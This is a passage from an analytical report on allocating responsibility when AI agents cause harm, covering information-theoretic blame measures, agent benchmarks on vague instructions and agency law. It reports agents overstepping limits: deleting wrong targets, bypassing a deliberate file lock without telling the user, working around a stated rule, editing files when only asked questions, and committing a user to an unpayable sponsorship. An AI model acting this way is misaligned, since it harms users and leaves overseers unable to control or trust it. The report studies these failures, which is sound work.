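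For dividing blame, the useful measure is how much the agent's choice at one decision varies across many runs. Arigbabu's action entropy instead covers all the steps in one or more runs, so it rises when the steps are varied even if the agent never departs from its routine. In his demonstration with synthetic logs, an agent that always took the same two steps had an action entropy of 1 bit, while its trajectory entropy, which compares whole runs, was zero.

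In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how consistently an agent acts in a given situation by merging identical situations from different runs and comparing what the agent did in each. They score each situation by the share of pairs of runs that took the same action. This estimates the probability that two independent runs would agree, and the negative logarithm of that probability is Rényi entropy of order two, which is closely related to Shannon's entropy. In one simulated household task, putting a saltshaker on a cabinet, five of ten runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. That gives 20 matching pairs out of 45, a score of 0.44. Later all ten runs reached a second countertop and acted identically from there, so by then the agent had practically no choice.

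A single rerun proves little. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found that agents given identical questions produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs on average. Even ten reruns are too few to detect rare acts reliably. If the true chance of deleting the backup is 1/64, ten runs will miss it about 85% of the time. An investigator needs about 190 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 765 if the chance is 1/256.

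Researchers can read an open model's action probabilities directly. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* for a customer-service agent that could call one of 16 tools or reply to the customer. At a fixed point in 53 tasks, the median entropy over those 17 actions was about 0.007 bits out of a possible 4.1, which means that in a typical task one action had nearly all the probability.

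Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. Xie and colleagues tried substituting a different model's probabilities when measuring text, and phi still fell from one level of input to the next as expected. This is weaker support for using a substitute with agents than it seems, because two models may agree on which sentences are likely and still differ in how readily they delete files, which is what is in dispute here.

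### What to compare the instruction with

With no instruction as the baseline, the most obvious choice, phi approaches 1 for any instruction that leaves the deletion possible. An idle agent deletes nothing, so the baseline probability approaches zero and its surprisal grows without limit. Phi is also very sensitive to the choice among less extreme baselines. If the instruction stays "free up space" and the chance of deletion under it stays at 1/4, phi is 0.33 for a baseline probability of 1/8, 0.67 for 1/64 and 0.90 for one in a million.

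Another option is to run the agent with the instruction blanked out. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this partway through recorded runs, replacing the task with "xxxx" and telling the models that they could ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of responses in a household simulation, 36.7% in a science simulation and 94.6% in a shopping simulation. In the household simulation, it acted 99.7% of the time when the history suggested an obvious next step and 28.9% when a choice was still open. These figures count any action, so they aren't baselines for a particular one, but they show how much an agent's earlier actions can influence what it does next.

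The comparison has to start at the beginning of the run to capture the instruction's influence on the agent's earlier steps. If an investigator blanks out the instruction just before the deletion but leaves the list of large folders in the agent's context, the agent may delete the backup anyway. The investigator may then wrongly conclude that the instruction contributed nothing, even though the agent listed the folders because the user asked it to free up space.

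A third baseline is a different instruction. Liu and colleagues use one in a training method that compares the surprisal of a response under its real task with its surprisal under a similar task. The ratio of the two surprisals can be converted into phi. A response three times as surprising under the other task has a phi of 0.67, the same as "free up space" in the table. *InfoPO* (2026), also a training method, measures how far a piece of user feedback shifts the agent's next action from its average over all the feedback the user might have given. Neither method was designed to assign blame, but comparison with other things the user might have typed is closer to what a court wants to know, and it can address the alleged fault directly. If the complaint is that the user set no limit, the natural comparison is the same request with the limit added. The weakness is that someone has to choose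 the alternatives, and the opposing sides will choose different ones.

Under any baseline, 1 − phi includes the effects of chance, the contents of the server and whatever the tools returned, so it is not the developer's share. When Xu and colleagues replaced one tool's reply with an error message, the agent's most likely next action changed in 15 of the 22 tasks where its choice had been at all open. Xie and colleagues found that raising a model's temperature, which makes its output more random, lowered phi for the same input. A deployer could therefore reduce the user's apparent contribution without the user typing anything different.

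Training can also reduce how much of an action the instruction accounts for. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on recorded tasks, the models generally came to rely less on the task description and more on the current situation. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. If an instruction accounts for little because the model has learned to disregard instructions, that is a reason to blame whoever trained it.

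### What counts as the same action

The measurement depends on which actions are counted as the same. Suppose the agent told to "free up space" deletes something in 95% of runs and deletes the backup in 25%. The instruction nearly determined what happened if all deletions count as one action, but it left the agent plenty of choice if deleting different folders counts as different actions.

Research on agents has not established a general rule for whether to include arguments (the details passed to a tool, such as a file path) when comparing actions. Ma and colleagues used agreement between runs to predict which tasks would succeed, and tried matching actions both ways. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.811 with arguments and 0.794 without. Matching by command name alone did slightly better in a setting with around 200 distinct commands, because the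 names already distinguished most operations.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared 1,140 runs and found that agents were more consistent in which tools they called (average similarity 0.87) than in the arguments they supplied (0.69). Ambiguous requests lowered both. Variation in the arguments did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign because much of it was differently worded searches and messages. That conclusion does not carry over to deletion, where the argument can determine whether the agent deletes a cache or the firm's only backup.

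For harm, grouping actions by consequence makes more sense, such as by whether the firm can recover the data. But very coarse groups lose information. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), a study of teams of agents, points out that a result with only two values can never have more than 1 bit of mutual information with anything, however strongly an earlier choice shaped the rest of the behaviour. An investigator who records only "backup lost" or "backup kept" will miss, for example, that the instruction sent the agent towards old archives in every run. The grouping should be fixed before the reruns start so that neither side can choose the one that suits it after seeing the counts.

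### One accident and the average

A court has to judge a single accident, but ResQu's entropies cannot be calculated from a single event. Douer and Meyer (2023) acknowledge this in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* and offer two substitutes. The first measures how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. The second measures how reasonable the decision was by comparing its expected payoff with that of the best available option.

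In one worked case, a warning system flags an item as a signal. The probability that the item is a signal is 72% on the system's evidence alone, 1% on the human's own observation alone, and 8% on both together. The combined figure is much closer to the human's, so the human supplied 79% of the information. Rejecting the item has an expected payoff of 7.6, against −8.4 for accepting it, so the human rejects it and earns the highest possible score for reasonableness. The item turns out to be a signal, and the human loses 20 points. The human therefore supplied most of the information behind the mistake without doing anything wrong.

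Phi can likewise be 1 for the user who cleared archive-2025 without knowing that the backup was inside. Unlike ResQu, phi has a value for a single act, but it is calculated from probabilities that describe what the agent would do over many runs. It therefore cannot explain why this run was one of the quarter that ended in deletion.

### Predictable acts and permitted acts

None of these measures reflects what the instruction meant. For example, if any mention of backups draws an agent's attention to them, "never touch backups" could raise the chance of deletion from 1/64 to 1/16. Phi would then be 0.33, and a user who expressly forbade the act would appear to have contributed a third of it. That may be accurate as a description of cause and effect, but it is an absurd reading of the instruction.

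Low entropy is no sign of obedience either, since an agent that deletes the backup on every run is perfectly consistent. In the shopping tasks that Ma and colleagues studied, agents acted very consistently on some tasks that they failed on every run. Xu and colleagues likewise warn that concentrated probabilities can mean a confident retry or a confident mistake. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) found that action entropy did not predict whether agents change their actions when a decisive reason, memory or veto changes, and ignore irrelevant cues. A user's prohibition is such a veto, so the direct test is to add and remove it and see whether the agent's actions change accordingly.

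### What a court could use

The most useful evidence is the raw counts, such as "The agent deleted the backup in 50 of 200 runs with the user's wording and in 3 of 200 with a routine maintenance request." A judge can follow these counts, and the other side can repeat the test. They can also be used to test two claims the parties are likely to make. A developer may say that the instruction left the agent no choice, which is hard to maintain if the agent did not delete the backup in 150 runs. If the agent almost never deleted it under other instructions, a user will have trouble arguing that it would have done so anyway. The expert should disclose the model version, the restored state, the baseline and the grouping, and show how the result changes under other reasonable choices. Douer and Meyer recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis whenever their own assumptions are in doubt.

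A court could not treat a phi of 0.67 as a two-thirds share of the damages, or as a 67% probability that the instruction caused the loss. It also could not use the figure to decide whether there was permission or carelessness, since both depend on facts the calculation doesn't include.

Often the agent can't be rerun, for example because the provider has withdrawn the model or nobody saved the state of the server. No outsider could restore the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh as it was that day. Even when reruns are possible, Douer and Meyer note that experts who use different statistical methods can reach different conclusions and confuse the court. Two experts with different baselines could report 0.33 and 0.90 for the same deletion without either making an error. The parties would do better to agree on the baseline before anyone reruns the agent.

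## What agents do when instructions are made vaguer

When nobody can rerun the agent that did the harm, an investigator can study how similar agents behave in controlled experiments. The most useful experiments change only the wording of the instruction and keep the task, files and tools the same. Their findings are averages over many tasks, so they cannot give the probabilities required to calculate the information measures for a single deletion. They can indicate which omissions from a user's instruction tend to have bad results, and how much the outcome depends on the developer's choices.

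### How UnderSpecBench scores a run

In July 2026, Ji and colleagues published UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting stale branches from a code repository, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each job on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. For each job, they wrote a fully explicit instruction and derived 31 variants by swapping phrases, making 2,208 prompts.

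The wording varies in three ways. Clarity of intent has four levels, from an explicit action to wording that drops the context and hints at a live system. Certainty of target also has four levels, from a unique name to phrases like "the old one" that could mean several objects. Reach of damage has two levels, with the same operation running either in a contained environment or on a shared or live system, where a mistake affects other people and nobody can undo it.

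For each job, the researchers listed the objects the agent should change and everything it must leave alone. After each run, a program checks the commands and the changes to the system against those lists. It records a wrong target if the agent acted on anything other than the intended object, and an over-scope action if the agent did more than the job required, even on the right object. In the backup example, deleting the wrong archive would be a wrong target, and wiping the whole folder to remove one old archive would be over scope. A run can include both errors. It counts as a safe success only if the agent performed the intended action and made neither error.

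### A vague target does the most damage

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness. They ran Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, an open harness. They also ran Haiku in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's harness, Codex. The table's last three columns show shares of the runs in which the agent acted.

| What the wording changed | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Over scope |
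|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from unique name to vaguest | 70.9% to 59.5% | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
| Intent, from explicit to vaguest | 72.3% to 58.5% | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |
| Reach, from contained to shared | 65.5% to 64.0% | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% | 54.9% to 54.3% |

A vague target made the agents only a little less likely to act, but when they did act they were nearly always wrong. They picked a plausible object from what they could see and acted on it. Vague intent did less harm because a uniquely named target often let the agent work out what the user wanted. Multiplying the columns shows that the agents overstepped in about 23% of all runs when the target had a unique name and about 54% when it was vaguest. These pooled figures are weighted towards DeepSeek-v4, which contributed more runs than the others.

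The scoring accounts for part of the fall to 8.6%. Each job has exactly one correct action, and an agent told to delete "the old one" when there are several candidates can't know which one the researchers meant, so almost any action counts as a violation. It is more telling that the agents still acted in 59.5% of those runs. The first row is also a warning to developers. Even when the target had a unique name, about a third of the actions overstepped, mostly because the agent did too much.

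The paper's abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The choice of denominator can change which agent looks worse. DeepSeek-v4 crossed a boundary in 46.3% of all its runs, more than any other combination. But it acted in 83% of its runs, so its rate among those was about 56%, at the bottom of the abstract's range. The rate over all runs is the better measure of what a user risked by sending the message.

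The most surprising result is that the agents behaved no differently when a command had greater reach. A person told that a command would affect a live system would normally slow down. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of response when they tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other contained a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or conflicting instructions. On the second kind, the agents refused or asked in 63.0% of tasks that would change something and 62.0% of tasks that only called for a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

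The rate of over-scope actions also depended on the type of work. Across all runs, it ranged from 14.4% for work such as closing issues to 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. In those last two areas, an agent often has to change a shared setting to reach one object, and the change affects everything else that uses the setting. Whoever gives an agent access to such settings therefore makes every later vague instruction riskier.

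### When agents ask

An agent that doesn't act may ask a question, refuse, or stop with a plan or a dry run. Refusals never exceeded 2.5% of runs in UnderSpecBench. Questions varied far more, and both the model and the harness mattered:

| Model | Harness | Asked | Overstepped | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 44.5% | 27.0% | 21.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode | 38.3% | 27.9% | 19.8% |
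| Codex-5.1-mini | Codex | 31.8% | 32.6% | 15.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini | OpenCode | 10.5% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | OpenCode | 1.7% | 46.3% | 36.8% |

Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex harness as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness offers asking as an explicit option, and they advise people to choose a harness that does. The table only partly supports that advice. The model overstepped just as often in both harnesses, so the extra questions did not replace harmful actions. It also had fewer safe successes in the Codex harness, though the test counted a run that ended in a question as one without action, and an answer might have turned some of those runs into safe successes.

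The agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, presumably because "which branch do you mean?" is easy to formulate. Making the intent vaguer did not steadily increase questions. With Haiku in Claude Code, the share of runs with a question rose from 30.2% to 63.1% as the intent became vaguer, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. Increasing how far the damage could reach hardly changed this share.

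Agents ask about limits even less often than they ask about goals. Huang and colleagues, whose agents often broke unstated limits, estimated what would have happened if the agents had received full answers to every question they asked. When limits were missing or ambiguous, compliance would have risen by only about 4.5 percentage points on average, because the agents seldom asked. When the goal was missing, they asked more often, and answers would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points.

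Developers can train agents to ask about vague instructions. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set. It also judged correctly whether a question was needed for about 84% of all instructions, vague or clear, so it was not asking every time. The test used short instructions, not live servers, but the result makes it harder for a developer to claim that agents cannot learn when to ask.

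### Removing the statement of what is allowed

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a different omission with OverEager-Bench, a set of 500 scenarios in which an agent can fully carry out a harmless request without overstepping. The paper reports about 7,500 tests across four harnesses and six models. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything. An ordinary test of ability would have passed it because it finished the task.

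The researchers also wrote 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether they stated what the user permitted. Removing that statement raised the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 (a model from the Chinese company Zhipu), from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

This effect was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, where the researchers varied the style of the request, the files and other features at the same time. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that didn't state the limits and 11.8% of those that did. That gap of 2.6 points could easily be due to chance. With about 167 scenarios at each level, a real difference of five points could go undetected, but probably not one of 17. Qu and colleagues accept that the paired scenarios show the upper end of the effect.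 When the limits weren't stated, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of one set of generated scenarios and 6.6% of another.

A user's lawyer would argue that if an agent still oversteps 11.8% of the time when the instruction lists what is out of bounds, the missing list cannot explain all the damage. The developer's lawyer would point to the 17-point jump, which came from changing only the statement. Both are fair uses of the evidence. The effect of a written limit evidently varies a lot from task to task, so an expert should test it on the task that went wrong if possible.

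### The same model in different harnesses

Qu and colleagues also ran three models in all four harnesses, with the following shares of overstepping:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and 27.7% in Claude Code. It completed 74.8% of tasks in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code, so the lower rate of overstepping wasn't a result of doing less work. The rule-based scoring produced some false alarms. It flagged 25 runs in a sample of 50, and human reviewers agreed with 19 of those flags. The researchers trace the errors to one type of scenario, which makes up 15 of the 500 scenarios, so the errors could account for at most three percentage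 points of the gap.

The researchers attribute the difference to OpenHands pausing to ask whether to continue, while the other harnesses proceed. This explanation is less certain than the numbers, because they had switched off interactive confirmation in every harness. In one OpenHands run, the agent deleted a file marked "do not delete" without pausing.

Ji and colleagues also switched confirmations off, and both experiments ran in sealed containers with some tools simulated. The rates apply best to an agent working alone. They probably overstate the risk when a user must approve each command, though perhaps not by much, since Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. A real workplace also contains clues, such as a colleague's message or a naming convention, that could help an agent find the right target.

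Later work supports the claim that the harness affects how agents behave, but not that one ranking of harnesses holds for every model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on compliance with banking conduct rules in five harnesses. One model complied in 93.6% of cases when the harness included a reviewer and in 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy, while another showed no detectable difference between harnesses. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of underspecified runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the success rate of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 8.6 points but lowered that of GPT-5.6-Sol by 8.1.

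This matters when different companies built the model and the harness. Either company might show that its own product performed well in a different pairing. The investigator should ask who chose the pairing that failed, possibly the deployer or the user, and whether anyone had tested it.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in UnderSpecBench and OverEager-Bench. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three newer ones: GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3. They cut each of 100 real coding sessions at a natural break and had another model continue it by playing the user and inventing the results of commands.

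In one test, the agent had to edit a file and found it locked. Without any rule about locked files, the three models bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. An agent could reasonably mistake the lock for a fault, so this is less bad than it looks. One GPT-5.6 Terra run is harder to excuse, because the agent correctly recognised the lock as deliberate, removed it and never told the user.

Lim and Neo then repeated the test with a rule in the project's instructions against editing or unlocking such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the lock. Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, the agent restated the rule and then reasoned, "I need to work around it."

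In another test, the user asked only questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 nevertheless changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When asked in one session whether a feature was feasible, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that it had already built it. Some changes were only to comments or documentation, which a human checker did not count as overstepping. Across all the tests, overeagerness scores averaged about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, so serious cases were rare.

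The newest models ask more questions, but often about things the user has already said. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model did so in 5% or fewer. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. On tasks that involved taking action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review first and in 16% when the user told them to act.

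OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The comparison did not vary the wording of the instructions, so it does not show how much a vague instruction still matters. A note added six days later to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

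### Which omissions count against whom

For a user, leaving out the target or the limits matters most. Without a target, the agent is likely to act on the wrong thing, though it may ask a question first. It usually doesn't ask about a missing limit. "Free up space on the server" leaves out both while giving the agent a clear goal, so it is about the worst wording in the backup example. Judging by the locked-file test, adding the four words "but never touch backups" would stop many current models. A user who knew about the backup and left those words out omitted an easy precaution.

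An agent told to "delete the old backup" may pick the wrong one if there are several. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from instructions in different ways and found that vague references such as "the file" often led agents to make confident, wrong assumptions. Agents were more likely to notice the gap when the detail was missing altogether. Huang and colleagues found lower success rates for missing information than for ambiguous information, which seems to contradict this, but nobody answered the agents' questions in their experiment, so stopping to ask counted as failing to finish. When the estimate included answers, the success rate was five points higher for tasks with a missing goal than for tasks with an ambiguous one. A user who specifies the target vaguely may therefore get less warning than one who forgets to specify it, despite being hardly more careless.

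A user might also write "careful, this is the live server" and expect the agent to take more care. In UnderSpecBench such cues made almost no difference. It would be harsh to blame the user for relying on a warning that any human assistant would have understood. The developer is better placed to know that the warning doesn't work, and can have the harness require confirmation for irreversible commands however the model interprets the wording.

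The harness results also limit how much a developer can blame on the instruction. If the same model, given the same requests, oversteps 25 times as often in one harness as in another, the wording cannot account for the difference. Like phi, this ratio does not convert into a share of the damages, but the claimant can ask why the developer did not build its product to behave more like the safer harness.

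A company selling a coding agent in late 2026 can be expected to know that agents guess at vague targets, seldom ask about limits and take little account of how much damage a command could do. The tests are public, and Qu and colleagues report that connecting a new agent to theirs takes about 100 lines of code. A firm that runs agents on shared infrastructure can be expected to know much the same, whether or not a court would call a particular accident foreseeable. An ordinary user probably knows only how the agent has behaved so far. If it has sometimes stopped to ask, the user may well assume that it asks whenever it is unsure, and so take its silence to mean that the instruction was clear enough.

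## Whether the instruction authorised the act

A user who tells an agent to free up space may never have permitted it to delete the backups, even if it does so nine times in ten. Lawyers decide what an instruction permitted using agency law, the rules for when one person (the principal) has another (here called the legal agent) act for them. Judges developed these rules for brokers and merchants, who often worked from a short letter and could not easily ask what it meant. US courts often follow the summary of the rules in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), though it is not a statute.

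### Express and implied authority

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, a legal agent has actual authority for an act if, when they act, they reasonably believe, based on what the principal has communicated to them, that the principal wants it done. A wish the principal kept private does not give them this authority.

Section 2.02 extends this to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law textbook, distinguishes express authority to do what the principal directed from implied authority to do what goes with it. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account, but may not sell a house. Someone hired to buy first editions may sign the purchase contract. But if the seller turns out to be the buyer's childhood bully and adds a clause requiring arbitration of all claims about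 the bullying, the legal agent has no authority to agree to that clause.

Terms that are part of the purchase are treated differently. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which the court held that terms printed on packages of roof shingles bound the homeowners whose roofers had opened the packages.

Section 2.02 also sets the standard for reading the instruction. If the legal agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the legal agent must read it as a reasonable person in their position would, given the context, the facts they have noticed and their duty to put the principal's interests first.

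In the backup example, "free up space on the server" gives no express authority to delete anything. Emptying a cache is plainly incidental to the goal. Deleting a folder of old archives might seem incidental too, but a reasonable assistant who saw that the archives were backups would wonder whether other copies existed, and without an answer would have no authority to delete them. "Clear the folder archive-2025" does give express authority, but under section 3.09 that authority ends when the legal agent should reasonably conclude from new circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. An assistant who opened the folder and found the firm's only backup should therefore stop, though one who had no reason to look inside could go ahead.

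The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz suggests that a user's settings and permission toggles could give an AI agent express authority, and that implied authority could arise when a user has repeatedly let the agent do similar tasks. Courts should be careful with the first suggestion. A cleaner with a master key has no permission to shred the files in every office, and a login that can delete anything is weak evidence that anyone wanted a particular deletion. The argument for implied authority could count against the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. The operator's habitual replies, such as "respond how you want", are good evidence that the agent had authority to answer comments, but weak evidence that it had authority to research a stranger's life.

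### Orders with two meanings

The leading case on ambiguous orders is *Ireland v. Livingston*, decided in 1872 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, had ordered 500 tons of sugar from Ireland's firm in Mauritius, adding that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped the firm find a suitable ship. The firm could get only about 400 tons at his price and shipped that. Livingston refused it, arguing that he had ordered a single full cargo. Lower-court judges disagreed about what his letter meant, and the Lords ruled for the firm. They held that if an order can fairly be read in two ways and the legal agent acts on one reading in good faith, the principal cannot disown the act because he meant the other.

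In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia applied this to a document that could reasonably be read as letting legal agents make provisional contracts, which would become binding unless the principals objected. If the other side had relied on that reading, a jury could treat the principals' silence over a reasonable time as consent. A principal who learns of a doubtful act therefore has a reason to object quickly.

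Later judges narrowed the protection. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the English Court of Appeal said that the legal agent's reading must be reasonable in all the circumstances. If the document is obviously ambiguous, the legal agent may have to ask before acting, if there is time, especially since modern communications make asking easy. A letter from Mauritius took weeks to reach Liverpool in 1872, whereas an AI agent can usually put a question on the user's screen within seconds, so a court following this reasoning would seldom excuse an AI agent that guessed what an instruction meant and then did something irreversible.

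The order "Delete the old backup" seems clear until the agent lists the folder and finds three backups. A human assistant who saw all three could hardly claim protection for picking one without asking. Yet the agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted in about 60% of runs when the target was described most vaguely. *Ireland v. Livingston* does not cover "Free up space", because that instruction has a clear meaning and only leaves the method open. A developer defending a deletion under that wording would have to argue that it was incidental to the goal, which is harder than arguing that the order had two fair readings.

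### Applying the rules to software

Under section 3.05 of the Restatement, "any person" can ordinarily be a legal agent, and software is not a person. The rule in *Ireland v. Livingston* also exists largely to protect the legal agent from a loss, and software has nothing to lose.

*Agents Aren't Agents* (2026) argues that AI systems cannot be legal agents, because they cannot make agreements, hold property or forfeit a licence. They also cannot offer the undivided loyalty the law expects, since the developer's standing instructions can override the user's. The paper proposes treating the company providing the service as the legal agent instead. *Mobley v. Workday* gives this some support. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explain that a US court let discrimination claims proceed in that case on the theory that a supplier of screening software could be liable as an agent of the employers using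 it.

If the provider is the legal agent, the rule on ambiguous orders could protect it, since it could argue that its product acted on one of two fair readings. The provider would also take on a legal agent's duties, including the duty under section 8.09 to stay within its authority and follow lawful instructions. Treating the provider as the legal agent fits a hosted service better than software that people download and run themselves, because section 1.01 requires a legal agent to agree to act for the principal. The developers of OpenClaw never agreed to do anything for MJ Rathbun's operator.

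In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law as a list of harms to prevent and then look for engineering that prevents them, rather than applying the rules to software directly. For example, the interfaces an agent uses to reach outside services can limit what it can do. Their advice is mainly for people who build agents, but courts could borrow the approach by holding the product to the standard of the reasonable reader. The court would ask whether a sensible person with the same instruction and the same information would have thought the act permitted. If so, the user has little to complain of, but if not, the developer should explain why its product read the instruction worse than a person would.

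The legal agent's good faith has no role in this version, and the remaining protection is a defence for the developer. The duty to ask is easier to transfer, because a developer can build a question into the harness and the interaction log will record whether the user saw it. No US court has settled these issues, and Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz describe responsibility for AI agents as an open question.

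### What outsiders may assume

An outsider who deals with a legal agent usually cannot see the principal's instructions. Section 2.03 protects the outsider through apparent authority, which exists when the outsider reasonably believes that the legal agent is authorised and that belief traces to something the principal said or did. The legal agent's own assurances do not create apparent authority.

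Suppose a firm puts an agent on its website to negotiate prices and privately tells it never to give more than 10% off. A customer who is offered 15% off can probably hold the firm to it, because the firm presented the agent as able to negotiate. A customer who talks the agent into a 99% discount probably cannot, since nobody could reasonably believe that the firm had approved it. A Canadian tribunal also held an airline responsible, on different grounds, after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

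Section 2.05 covers a person who carelessly lets an outsider believe that a transaction is on that person's account. The outsider must also have changed position to their detriment because of that belief, for example by turning away another buyer.

None of this affects the case of the deleted backup, because no outsider relied on anything. But when an agent buys, sells or promises something, the user can owe an outsider money for an act the instruction did not authorise.

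### Detours and frolics

Authority mainly governs contracts. When an employee injures someone or damages property, the employer's liability depends on the scope of employment, which can include acts that the employer forbade. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had to pay after its driver obstructed a rival bus, which it had told its drivers not to do. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an act is outside the scope only if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

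Courts call a small departure from the job a detour and a complete one a frolic. A delivery driver who leaves the route to buy lunch is on a detour, and the employer is still liable if the van hits a cyclist. A driver who takes the van to another city to see a friend is on a frolic, and the employer is not liable for an accident on that trip. By this standard, an agent that deleted backups to free up space would still be within the scope of its work, even if the user had written "never touch backups".

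Yao proposes that when an agent abandons the user's goal for another, this drift should be treated as a "computational frolic". The user would then have no vicarious liability. The developer would be strictly liable for a design defect, because the system it sold could leave the shared plan without being forced to check with the user.

One objection is that section 7.07 depends on what the employee intended, and software has no purposes of its own. The driver visits a friend because he wants to. As *Agents Aren't Agents* points out, an AI agent has no interests to protect and only follows rules that trainers, providers and users have imposed on it. The United Nations commission on trade law's guide to a model law on automated contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) likewise describes automated systems as tools with no independent will. If a frolic requires a private purpose, an AI agent can never go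 on one, and a user who is vicariously liable for an agent would never be released from that liability.

Yao's sorting rule offers a reply, since it identifies drift from the steps in the log and does not require knowing the system's purpose. Courts cannot directly observe an employee's purpose either, and often infer a driver's purpose from the route the driver took.

The reply offers a convincing way to identify drift but a weaker reason for the consequences that Yao attaches to it. Someone injured by an employee on a frolic can still sue the employee, but they can't sue drifting software, so Yao has to use product liability to make the developer pay. A claimant could rely on product liability without mentioning frolics. On the view of English law that Mishcon de Reya describes, the user has no vicarious liability to be released from. Even a true frolic releases an employer only from liability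 for the employee's wrong, so MJ Rathbun's operator would still be liable for any carelessness of their own, such as leaving the agent running for six days after the attack.

### The Davos sponsorship

The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report from March, gives the fullest account of how Sebastian Heyneman's agent committed him to a sponsorship at Davos. Heyneman runs a tiny startup in San Francisco. Overnight in January, the agent texted people connected with the event and negotiated at length with a businessman in Switzerland. It got Heyneman his speaking slot, but in return it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to get in.

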